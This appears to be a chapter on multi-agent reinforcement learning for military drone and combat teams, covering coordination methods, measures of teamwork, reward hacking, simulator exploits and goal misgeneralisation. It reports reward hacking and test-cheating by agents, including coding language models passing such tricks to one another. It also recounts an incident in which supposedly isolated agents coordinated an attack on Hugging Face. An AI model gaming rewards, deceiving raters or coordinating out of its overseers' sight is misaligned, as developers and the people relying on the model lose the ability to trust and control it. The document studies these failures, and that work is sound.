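Two aircraft that attack from different sides at the same moment are harder to fight than two that arrive one after the other. Fixed rules can produce such teamwork without any learning. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds produced lifelike flocks by giving every simulated bird the same rules: keep clear of your neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay near them. Each bird responds only to those close by, so the flock needs no leader and carries on if it loses members. But a designer who wants an ambush has to work out local rules that produce one, and it is hard to predict how a large group will behave from its members' rules.

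Explicit orders avoid that guesswork. A commander, either a person or a program, gives each unit its task. Möbius and colleagues trained an agent that does this for up to ten companies. Command of this kind works as long as the commander knows enough about each unit's situation and the orders reach the units.

When agents learn, designers reward results instead of writing local rules or orders, so any joint behaviour has to come out of training. *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (2023) tested how little the reward function needs to contain. Predators gained 1 point for a catch, and prey lost 1 point when caught. Most earlier RL studies of swarms had used rewards that encouraged swarming, explicitly or indirectly. Without such rewards, the prey still learned to flock and swirl, and the predators learned to spread out. Flocking can therefore come from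 fixed rules or from learning, and an observer can't tell which from its appearance alone.

### Teammates that keep changing

An agent that learns alone can rely on its simulator. If an action led to a good shot in a certain position yesterday, it will do so just as often today. In a team, the result also depends on teammates whose policies are changing. Write $a_i$ for the agent's own action and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ for everyone else's. The chance that the agent ends up in state $s'$ is

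$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\boldsymbol{\pi}_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s).$$

The simulator fixes $P$, but the other agents' policies $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{-i}$ change with every update, so the world the agent is trying to learn keeps changing. This problem is known as non-stationarity. Stored experience also goes out of date. PHANG-MAN's memory held up to five million steps, and in a team the oldest steps might show teammates flying in ways they no longer do.

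An example with invented numbers shows how this affects learning. Two drones each choose once whether to attack a target or wait. They can overwhelm the defence together, but a lone attacker will probably not survive. Each cell gives drone A's reward, then drone B's.

| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 10, 10 | −10, 4 |
| A waits | 4, −10 | 4, 4 |

Suppose B attacks with probability $p$. If A attacks, its expected payoff is $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$. If A waits, it gets 4 whatever B does. Attacking is therefore better only when $p$ is above 0.7. When B attacks 90% of the time, A's expected payoff from attacking is 8. If B's policy shifts to attacking 50% of the time, that payoff falls to 0, even though the simulator has not changed.

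Untrained drones that choose at random attack half the time. Each then learns that waiting brings a higher average reward and attacks less often, which further lowers the reward the other can expect from attacking. They end up waiting and receive 4 each, although they could have received 10. *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (Barton, Waytowich and Asher, 2018) describes this kind of problem, in which policies that are best for the individual "shadow" a better joint solution.

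Suppose instead that both drones receive the sum of their rewards, which is 20 if both attack, 8 if both wait and −6 if only one attacks. If the other drone attacks with probability $p$, the expected reward is $20p - 6(1-p) = 26p - 6$ for attacking and $-6p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 14p$ for waiting. Attacking is better when $p$ is above 0.35, so drones that start with a 50% chance of attacking learn to attack.

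A shared reward lowers the threshold because it counts B's gain as well as A's. If B attacks, A gains 6 for itself and 20 for B by joining in, but an individual reward counts only the 6. If A attacks alone, it loses 14 and B loses nothing, so the penalty is the same under either reward. Designers can also give each drone its own reward plus a fraction $\alpha$ of its partner's. The threshold is then $0.7/(1+\alpha)$, so drones that begin by attacking 50% of the time learn to attack if $\alpha$ is above 0.4. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, however, two drones that hardly ever attack will still learn to wait.

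### Training together, acting apart

Centralised training with decentralised execution reduces the instability by giving the learning algorithm more information than the agents will have in use. During training, the critic can receive the full state of the simulation, while the actors, which choose the actions, receive only their own observations. The designers can discard the critic once training ends.

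An influential version is MADDPG, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each agent has its own critic, which receives every agent's state and action. In the two-drone example, a critic that receives only A's action has to estimate $20p - 10$, which changes whenever B's policy does. A critic that receives both actions has to learn two fixed values for A: 10 for a joint attack and −10 for a lone one. In a longer mission, the value of an action also depends on what teammates will do later, so even a critic that receives every agent's state and action has to adjust to some extent as their policies change.

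MAPPO applies the same idea to PPO, the algorithm behind Heron's Falco, with one central critic for the whole team. Llanes, Williams and colleagues used it in *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to train small drones to get past defenders. The drones were identical, so they shared one actor network, which learned from every drone's experience. Training maximises the usual PPO objective, averaged over the drones. Each drone's term uses its own action probabilities, but all the drones share the same advantage $\hat{A}$, which measures how much better the team did than the critic predicted.

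Value decomposition, by contrast, splits the team's value among its members. In QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2018, each agent has a value function $Q_i$ based on what it can observe. A further network, used only in training, mixes these into an estimate for the team, $Q_{\text{tot}}$, under the condition

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

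Raising one agent's value then never lowers the team's value. If every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team's estimated value is also at its highest. Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million possible joint actions, but they can find the one with the highest estimated value by comparing ten values each.

The condition rules out some simple situations, including the two drones. The team does better if A attacks when B attacks (20 against −6) and if A waits when B waits (8 against −6). When A can't observe B's choice, QMIX has to rank A's actions the same way in both cases, so it can only approximate this table. A simpler method that adds up the agents' values has the same limitation, and what it learns depends on its data. If the data come from drones that attack independently with probability $p$, the best-fitting sum favours attacking only when $p$ is above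 0.35, the same threshold as before. Splitting up the value makes it easier to choose actions, but the drones can still get stuck waiting.

### Who earned the reward

A shared reward doesn't show which agents contributed to it. Suppose each of two drones attacks half the time, and the team's reward averages 4. If drone A then attacks while drone B waits, and the team gets −6, the result is 10 below average. With a shared advantage, A's attack and B's waiting each get −10.

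Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a finer division of credit in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017). For each agent, the critic compares the team's value with what it would have been, on average, if that agent had chosen again and everyone else had done the same:

$$A^i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi^i(a' \mid o^i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a')\big).$$

Here $o^i$ is what agent $i$ observes. If B waits, the team gets −6 when A attacks and 8 when A waits, an average of 1, so A's attack gets $-6 - 1 = -7$. If A attacks, the team gets 20 when B attacks and −6 when B waits, an average of 7, so B's waiting gets $-6 - 7 = -13$. B gets the lower score because switching its action would have helped the team more. But the method depends on the critic's estimates for actions that nobody took, and errors in those estimates can assign credit to the wrong agent.

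Credit matters most when an agent does nothing useful. A third drone that circles far from the fight and has no effect on it still earns the same team reward as the two that attack. A shared advantage makes circling more likely when their attack succeeds and less likely when it fails. These changes cancel out on average, so training doesn't steadily push the third drone towards helping. It may even learn to stay away if the other two can already win, because its early attempts to join in may get in their way and lower the team's reward.

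The counterfactual method gives circling an advantage of zero when the alternatives would have made no difference either. This prevents false credit but doesn't identify a better action. With individual rewards, an agent gains nothing by idling. Selmonaj and colleagues used this approach, rewarding each commander for its own aircraft's kills. But an agent rewarded individually may ignore how its choices affect its teammates, as the waiting drone did when its partner attacked alone and lost 20 points.

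### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration that a team reward can be enough for agents to learn to coordinate came from OpenAI in 2019. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of up to three hiders and three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of the seekers' sight and lost one if any of them was visible, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Both teams learned by self-play, with a critic that received the full state of the simulation.

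The agents received no reward specifically for using boxes or ramps, or for building shelters. The seekers first learned to chase. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could use them. Later, the seekers found that a quirk of the simulator's physics let them stand on a box and move it beneath them, so they could "surf" to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well.

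The hiders also divided up the work, often fetching separate boxes when building a shelter. They may have been coordinating, but two agents that each went for the nearest free box could behave in much the same way without taking any account of each other. Researchers need more than recordings and scores to distinguish these cases.

### High scores with little coordination

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) tested whether teams that score well actually coordinate. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) had three pursuers chase one evader across a flat, bounded arena. The evader's top speed was 25% higher than the pursuers' and its maximum acceleration was 33% higher, so a lone pursuer would find it very hard to catch the evader. Whenever any pursuer touched the evader, all three pursuers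 got the same reward.

The study compared three kinds of pursuer team. "Chasers" headed straight for the evader at full acceleration and ignored one another. "Springs" did the same, but simulated springs between them constrained their positions and speeds, which forced them to coordinate. The third team learned with MADDPG over 100,000 episodes. Over ten test episodes each, the Chasers averaged a reward of 1.85, the Springs 4.29 and the MADDPG team 13.70.

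To measure coordination separately from the score, Barton and colleagues used convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology. If pursuer A influences pursuer B, then B's movements should contain information about A's. Researchers therefore try to reconstruct A's movements from the record of B's. If the reconstruction gets more accurate as the record gets longer, they treat this as evidence that A influenced B.

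Pursuers that chase the same evader will move in related ways even if they ignore each other. To account for this, the team made one pursuer stop chasing during the test and move like a double pendulum, which swings irregularly. Any trace of those swings in the other pursuers' movements had to come from that pursuer and not from the evader's path.

The Springs showed a strong influence, and the Chasers showed none. The trained pursuers had by far the highest score, but their influence was barely distinguishable from that of the Chasers. The Springs were the most coordinated team by this measure, yet they scored less than a third as much as the trained pursuers. A team's score is therefore not a reliable indicator of how coordinated it is.

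But the test could miss coordination that took place in normal play, because the trained pursuers had never had a teammate that swung like a pendulum. They might have responded to a teammate that was chasing the evader and ignored one that wasn't.

### Shifting a teammate's apparent position

*State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024) describes another ARL method, which alters an agent's perception of a teammate rather than the teammate itself. The researchers record a normal episode. For each time step, they then feed the agent's network the same observation with one teammate's position shifted horizontally, vertically or both. If the network outputs a different movement, the agent's behaviour depends on where it perceives that teammate to be. In the pursuit task, each pursuer has two teammates, and the researchers use five sizes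 of shift in three directions, so they test up to 30 altered observations per time step, leaving out any that would put the teammate outside the arena.

The measure is the percentage change in velocity,

$$\omega = \frac{v - v'}{v} \times 100,$$

where $v$ is the original velocity in one direction and $v'$ the velocity after the shift. It exaggerates changes when the agent is almost still. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 counts as 20%, while a drop of the same size from 0.01 to −0.09 counts as 1,000%. Zaroukian and colleagues therefore remove extreme values before they summarise the results. They can also compare A's effect on B with B's effect on A, which shows whether one agent adapts more than the other.

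Results from this method point in the opposite direction from those of the pendulum test. According to *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2022), two ARL studies that used the method provide evidence that teammates significantly influence agents trained with MADDPG. One of those studies used the same kind of pursuit task as Barton and colleagues. Both findings can be right, because shifting a position tests whether the network uses information about a teammate at all, while cross mapping tests whether the influence of a teammate's movements can be detected in the agent's behavior over a whole episode. An agent could react to its teammates in many small ways that are hard to detect in that behavior.

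Neither method establishes that reacting to teammates helps. A pursuer might swerve whenever a teammate came near and catch the evader less often as a result. To measure the benefit, researchers could replace one pursuer with a recording of its path from another episode, which would still move like a trained pursuer but couldn't respond to anyone. Because the recording can't respond to the evader either, they would also have to compare the loss in score with the loss when the pursuer still responds to the evader but can't perceive its teammates.

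### What position maps add

Sharma and colleagues used maps of where an agent spends its time. They trained one set of three pursuers and an evader with MADDPG, then kept the evader and replaced its pursuers with scripted ones. Chasers headed for the evader's current position, and Interceptors headed for the closest point at which they could cut it off. Neither type considered its teammates. Each team played 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

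| Pursuers | Total contacts with the evader |
|---|---|
| 3 Chasers | 144 |
| 2 Chasers, 1 Interceptor | 907 |
| 1 Chaser, 2 Interceptors | 1,109 |
| 3 Interceptors | 1,377 |
| 3 trained pursuers | 99,700 |

The trained pursuers made about 72 times as many contacts as the best scripted team. They had trained against the same evader for 100,000 episodes, so the difference may come from learning its habits rather than from teamwork.

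The maps show that the evader flew in tight circles against scripted pursuers, with an average radius of 0.50 to 0.55 in an arena two units wide. Against trained pursuers, its average radius was 0.75 to 0.85. The researchers also divided the arena into a grid and used ten standard classification programs to identify which team the evader had faced, based on how long it spent in each square. All ten were right at least 96% of the time. Position maps are therefore good for detecting changes in an agent's behaviour, but they can't show whether pursuers respond to one another.

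The circling also shows that a policy can contain behaviour that never appears with its training partners. Testing agents only with the teammates and opponents they trained with would miss such behaviour. However, these results come from a single trained set of agents, and another training run might have produced an evader that behaves differently.

### Doctrine as a starting position

ARL has also tried to help teams find useful tactics by giving them some military doctrine. *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements* (Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2021) used StarCraft II, with eight marines on each side and two hills that nobody could cross or shoot over. The doctrine was envelopment, in which one force holds the enemy's attention from the front while another attacks from the side or rear. The learning side earned 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning,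 and lost nothing for its own casualties. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy, which reacted when marines entered areas with sensors.

The lightest form of the doctrine only split the marines into two groups with separate starting positions. In a heavier form, a script also moved both groups into place for the envelopment before the learned policy took over. Basak and colleagues trained ten independent models of each kind for a million steps.

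| What the doctrine supplied | What the enemy noticed | Average win rate | Average own losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the group that set off a sensor | 70% | 2.4 |
| Separate starting positions | Only the group that set off a sensor | 91% | 2.1 |
| Separate starting positions | Both groups | 100% | 1.8 |
| Starting positions and a scripted approach | Only the group that set off a sensor | 92.5% | 2.8 |

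Three of the ten models without doctrine learned to do nothing. They lost almost nobody, which makes the average losses in the top row misleadingly low. Unlike the waiting drones in the earlier example, these marines earned no reward for staying safe, so poor exploration is a more likely explanation than caution.

The win rates are weaker evidence for doctrine than they appear. One comparison is between the ten models without doctrine and the ten that had separate starting positions and an enemy that noticed both groups. Three of these twenty models did nothing, and all three were in the same set of ten. Even if doctrine made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in five. The enemy's awareness also differs between the two sets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of doctrine.

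The change in tactics is much clearer. All ten models in that doctrine group learned to lure the enemy into an ambush. One group of marines advanced, set off a sensor and retreated past a hill, while the other waited at the hill's edge and attacked from the side. Seven of the ten models with the same starting positions but a less aware enemy also did this. None of the models without doctrine learned to split up and ambush. The roles were emergent, since nobody had scripted the lure or the retreat, but the designers had already divided the force.

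Basak and colleagues conclude that learning alone produced no militarily useful coordination. This goes a little too far, since their best model without doctrine drew the enemy forward, fell back and concentrated its fire, though it was the only one of the ten to do so. The study also lacks a useful control, a force split into two groups at positions unrelated to envelopment. If that force did equally well, the benefit would come from dividing the force and not from doctrine. The ambush may also depend on the enemy's program, which responded to the groups in the order they set off sensors. Basak and colleagues call the program highly exploitable and plan to test a better opponent.

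### Recent drone teams

Later studies apply these methods to drones that chase, evade or search. In *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025) trained a team of drones to protect a sensitive site. The drones had to choose their movements to detect and track as many intruders as possible, so some may need to keep searching while others follow intruders already found. The researchers report good performance in extensive simulations with varying numbers of drones.

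*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that pursuers learned coordinated attempts to catch an evader and recovered when an attempt failed. They also caught it more often than several rule-based methods did, with fewer crashes. The evidence for coordination comes from observing the trained policies' behavior, and all tests were in simulation. Given what ARL found, we can't tell from the catch rate whether the pursuers were responding to one another.

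Llanes and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Sandia National Laboratories, chose a task that is hard to complete without teamwork. Two evaders have to reach a goal guarded by two pursuers that can accelerate harder than they can. Each pursuer follows a fixed guidance rule and has information only about its own target, so it can't avoid the other pursuer. If the evaders cross paths at the right moment, their pursuers may collide.

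The designers supplied the sub-goal of making the pursuers collide, and the evaders learned how to fly to achieve it. The evaders' team got 30 points for each evader that reached the goal and 10 when the pursuers collided. Against pursuers that flew straight at their targets, 96.5% of evaders reached the goal. About 94% did against pursuers that used a more advanced rule, which accounts for the target's acceleration. With a hand-designed cooperative method, 79% reached the goal against the advanced rule.

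Llanes and colleagues also tested evaders trained one against one. In two-against-two fights, only 23% of these reached the goal against the simple rule and 9.5% against the advanced one. The gap between them and the team-trained evaders suggests that training as a team matters a great deal, but part of it may arise because evaders trained against a single pursuer could not learn that pursuers can collide. Training a single evader against two pursuers would show how much of the gap comes from learning to exploit collisions and how much from working with a partner.

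The task was harder for larger teams. With four agents on each side, 86% of evaders got through against pursuers using the simple rule and 54% against pursuers using the advanced one. The evaders tended to gather in small groups and turn abruptly, which bunched the pursuers together.

The team also flew the two-against-two policy on four very small real quadrotors. Both evaders reached the goal after leading the pursuers into a collision, defined as coming within 0.5 metres of each other, compared with 0.2 metres in simulation. The flight shows that a learned team tactic can work outside the simulator, though the drones flew at less than one metre per second in a room where cameras supplied their exact positions.

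### Partners the agents have never met

Agents that train together can learn to depend on each other's habits. Sharma and colleagues note that teams trained separately under identical conditions behave differently. Even if each team performs well, its members may not be interchangeable with those of another team.

Suppose that, in the two-drone example, one training run produces a pair that always attacks and another produces a pair that always waits. With the summed reward, the attacking pair gets 20 and the waiting pair gets 8. A team with one drone from each pair gets −6, worse than either pair, although neither drone's behavior has changed.

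A human partner creates the same difficulty. If a person attacks half the time, a drone that always attacks will average 7 with that person, compared with the 20 it got in training. Attacking is still the better choice, because always waiting would average 1. But if the person attacks only a quarter of the time, attacking averages 0.5 and waiting 4.5. Training with a partner that always attacks gives the drone no incentive to learn to detect this and switch to waiting.

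Barton and colleagues also warn that agents trained with people may learn to rely on them as little as possible if human behaviour is too hard to predict. Such an agent could score well and still be a poor teammate. They propose rewarding coordination directly by adding a measure of causal influence to the training objective, up to a level that the designers set. An agent may pursue the task at its partner's expense if that level is too low, while agents may just react to each other and neglect the task if it is too high. The proposal was untested, and it would have the weaknesses of whatever measure it used.

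A more familiar remedy is to train the agent with a varied set of partners, much as league play uses varied opponents. This only prepares the agent for the kinds of partner in the set, though. A set of learned policies may not include any partner that hesitates, misreads the situation or changes the plan halfway through, as people do.

### When communications fail

Under decentralised execution each agent chooses its own actions, but how much this protects against jamming depends on what the agent needs to observe. In Llanes and colleagues' system, every evader's observation includes the position, velocity and attitude of all the drones on both sides, and which pursuer is chasing whom. Each drone's commands come from its own copy of the policy, but without a data link or excellent sensors the policy would have little information to work with. In the flight test, the radio link's delay and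 limited capacity were among the main problems, even though the drones flew indoors and nobody was jamming the link.

Agents that trained with a perfect link may also rely on it too much. Suppose drone A attacks and signals B to join in, and B attacks only if the signal arrives, which happens with probability $q$. With the summed reward, the attack is worth an average of $26q - 6$ to the team. If A stays silent, both wait and the team gets 8, so attacking is better only when $q$ is above about 0.54. With a perfect link in training, the drones would learn to attack every time. If jamming then cut $q$ to 0.4, attacking would average only 4.4, but the drones would not have learned in training to wait instead.

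In *Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) build limited communication into the task. Their quadrotors have to cover several target zones in formation while evading pursuers. Each one estimates the overall situation from its own observations and its neighbours' messages, so it doesn't need a link to the whole swarm. It still needs some of those messages to arrive, so designers who expect jamming would have to include lost and delayed messages in training and also test the team with no messages at all.

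An enemy has good reason to attack these links. *Strategic Maneuver and Disruption with Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2022), an ARL study, treats limiting or preventing an opponent's coordination as a military aim in itself.

### Coordination nobody wanted

Agents may also coordinate when their developers mean to keep them apart. In July 2026, non-military agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and a Redwood Research contractor, concluded that the agents had coordinated the attack among themselves. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been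 in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. Developers who need agents to stay isolated therefore have to test the isolation, though the incident does not show how often trained combat agents would do something similar.

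## When the agent earns its reward and misses the aim

An agent can earn a high reward in training and still be useless to a commander. The cause may be the reward function, the simulator, a narrow range of training scenarios, or an enemy's interference with the trained policy. Developers need to know which, because a better reward function won't fix a faulty simulator, and improving either one won't stop an enemy from feeding the agent false data.

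### A reward that measures the wrong thing

The simulated squad that earned most of its points by walking towards the enemy was probably a case of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from the proxy, which the agent trains on. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true return of policy $\pi$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its expected proxy return. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

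$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

An agent that moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves its score and does its job worse.

Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose among its actions at random, in any proportions, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions is constant. For example, the designers might reward damage to the enemy when the commander wants an area kept clear.

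| Behaviour | Proxy (damage done) | True value (area kept clear) |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 0 | 0 |
| Drive the enemy off | 1 | 9 |
| Destroy the enemy | 10 | 10 |

The proxy can mislead even though it ranks these three behaviours in the same order as the true value. An agent that always drives the enemy off scores 1 on the proxy and 9 on true value. An agent that retreats from 80% of fights and destroys the enemy in the other 20% averages 2 on both, so its proxy score is twice as high even though its true value is much lower. This couldn't happen if the agent had to use the same behaviour in every fight.

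This definition is strict, since one bad pair of policies is enough even if training never goes near it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that begins with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in air combat might be a scripted pilot. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy meets. Hacking occurs if the policy $\tilde\pi^*$ that is best by the proxy does worse than the reference policy by the true reward:

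$$J(\tilde\pi^*) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. In the example, the policy that scores best on the proxy reward always destroys the enemy, which is also the best result under the true reward, so the newer definition does not count this as reward hacking. But an agent whose training ended at the 80–20 mixture would still be a bad one.

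A flawed reward term can look harmless, as a case from the video game StarCraft II shows. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. They rewarded damage to enemy units' hit points and shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. According to Samvelyan's account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents that could have finished off a Protoss unit instead repeatedly let its shield recover and shot the shield down again.

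Some invented numbers show how this pays. Suppose an enemy has 80 hit points and 80 shield points, and the agents do their damage almost instantly. Killing it straight away earns 160. If the shield takes 30 steps to regrow and the discount factor is 0.99, shooting down the shield again and again is worth

$$\frac{80}{1 - 0.99^{30}} \approx 307.$$

Raising the bonus for the kill to 150 points would change the agents' behaviour, though 100 points would not be enough. The designers could also subtract regrown shield from the reward, as potential-based shaping would do, so that the agents gain nothing by waiting for the shield to regrow and shooting it again.

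Developers couldn't detect this from a chart of total reward, because the reward rises just as it does in successful training. Kills per battle, the length of battles, or a recording of almost any fight would show the problem. Developers therefore need to track some measure of success that the agent isn't trained on.

Other mismatches don't show up in the obvious statistics either. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich et al., 2021) describes work at the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) on artificial commanders for TigerClaw, a brigade-scale attack in which a Blue force must cross a dry riverbed. In the StarCraft II version, Blue gained 10 points for crossing and 10 for each Red unit destroyed, and lost 10 for retreating and 10 for each of its own units destroyed. Losing one unit to destroy one enemy unit therefore left the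 score unchanged, and a trade that also helped Blue cross the riverbed produced a net gain.

Goecks and colleagues found that learned policies were willing to sacrifice units for a higher final reward, which a human commander might not accept. They penalised losses to discourage this, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. Nobody would have noticed the problem from the averages, because in the StarCraft version the trained commander scored slightly more than a human player and lost fewer units. Someone would have to check which units it sacrificed and what it gained in return.

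The problem remains when people judge the agent's behaviour. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched pairs of video clips of a robot hand and picked the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues. Anything left out of a recording of a simulated battle could mislead an officer rating it in the same way.

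### A simulator that permits the impossible

Even when the reward function is sound, an agent can win by exploiting a simulator error, with tactics that would fail outside the simulator. In early experiments at ARL, an agent exploited a fault that let armoured units cross impassable terrain. The TigerClaw scenario is built around a riverbed with few crossing points, where a defender can concentrate its forces. If tanks could cross anywhere, the agent's plan might beat every simulated defence but be useless to a real brigade.

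Goecks and colleagues warn that developers often miss such exploits during training and discover them only by carefully examining the trained agent's behaviour. They consider visualisation tools essential for this and want better ones. The reward doesn't reveal the problem, because the algorithm is optimising it as specified.

Even a plausible result may depend on the simulator. ARL also ran TigerClaw in OpSim, a military planning tool. Over 100 test battles, a learned commander lost an average of about 0.4 units, while a commander that followed expert-written rules lost about 4. The learned commander also raised Red's average losses from 5.4 to 8.4. It did this by fighting only with its most lethal units, equipped with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping vulnerable units away from the enemy. This may be good tactics, but it may also reflect how OpSim models infantry,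 and casualty figures from OpSim aren't enough to tell which.

The StarCraft battles produced a stranger exploit. Jakob Foerster, who worked on them, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in the first experiments without reward shaping, and training seemed to be going well. But the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Control then returned to the game's built-in program, a fairly competent player, which did the fighting. The researchers had meant to reward winning, but the agents earned that reward by learning only to leave the area. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over.

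The hide-and-seek agents discussed earlier behaved similarly. In an early version without outer walls, the hiders picked up a movable wall and kept running away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the space, the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the outer wall and the seekers could no longer use them.

When the simulator is itself a neural network, an agent can also exploit the network's errors. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network that had learned to imitate the shooting game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or put out their fireballs as they formed, neither of which works in the real game. An agent could exploit errors in a learned model of missile performance in the same way.

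Goecks and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to strengthen simulators, since exploits like these can reveal faults in them. An agent tries thousands of things that no officer would think of, such as driving a tank at a cliff. However, this will mainly uncover outright errors. Falco's head-on attack instead relied on exact position data and a cone-shaped gun, both of which APL had deliberately put into the simulator.

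### How often agents hack their rewards

*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, contains 26 such anecdotes. Researchers recounted 16 of them first-hand for the collection, and the rest come from interviews, publications and other public accounts. The anecdotes are good evidence that these failures happen and of how. But they were chosen because they are surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often training runs fail this way.

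Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tried to measure how often reward hacking occurs. The original version of their paper covers 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3%. The rate for the whole set is 23.7%, but most of those labels came from the researchers' own detection programs, and the researchers warn that this is circular.

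Neither figure is an estimate for military agents. The environments were mostly arcade games, simulated robots and grid worlds, and the team had designed three of the fifteen to provoke hacking. The rate also varied, from 16.2% for the simulated robots to 28.7% for the arcade games. Among the algorithms, it was highest for A3C, at 26.4%. (ARL used A3C to train its StarCraft commander.)

In a separate experiment of 600 runs, Shihab and colleagues varied the reward functions. Aligning the reward closely with the true objective had the largest effect, reducing hacking by 31.2%. Frequent rewards reduced it by 18.7% compared with rare ones, but they helped most when they were also well aligned, so the result doesn't support adding intermediate rewards without regard to alignment.

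The team then tested several remedies.

| Remedy | Reduction in hacking | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural constraints | 28.1% | 5.7% |
| Rebalanced rewards | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| Several objectives instead of one | 41.3% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% |
| All combined | 54.6% | 9.1% |

A 54.6% reduction would lower a hacking rate of 21.3% to 9.7%, or almost one episode in ten. The paper describes these conditions as favourable and expects worse trade-offs in deployed systems. It also reports that hacking in three simulated applications fell from between 11.6% and 18.7% to between 2.9% and 4.2%. That is a reduction of at least 64%, which appears inconsistent with the stated maximum of 54.6%.

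Automatic detection has limits too. The detectors found 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacked. If 213 of 1,000 episodes were hacked, they would catch 174, miss 39 and raise 48 false alarms. If only 10 were hacked and the error rates stayed the same, they would catch 8 and raise about 60 false alarms. The method also needs a well-defined true objective to compare the reward with, and a military designer who had one might have used it as the reward.

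Reward hacking can also spread between agents. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that when language models trained to write code shared code, memory and plans, they also passed on tricks for cheating automated tests. The share of submissions that cheated ranged from zero to about 85%, depending on which model received the code, and code review reduced the problem.

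### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even with a correct reward function and an accurate simulator, if pursuing that goal earned the same reward throughout training as pursuing the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

The standard experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Let $R$ be the reward for getting the coin and $R'$ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. For every completed training level,

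$$R = R' = 1.$$

The reward therefore gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They counted this separately from failures of skill, such as dying or getting stuck. The agent that ran past the coin still played well, but it pursued a goal its designers had not intended.

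A success rate can easily make this failure look like partial success. In another version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent trained on 100,000 levels and then got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin's position was random. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and according to the study, the difference plausibly came only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Coins often lie on the way to the right-hand end of a level. When one didn't, the trained agent carried on past it.

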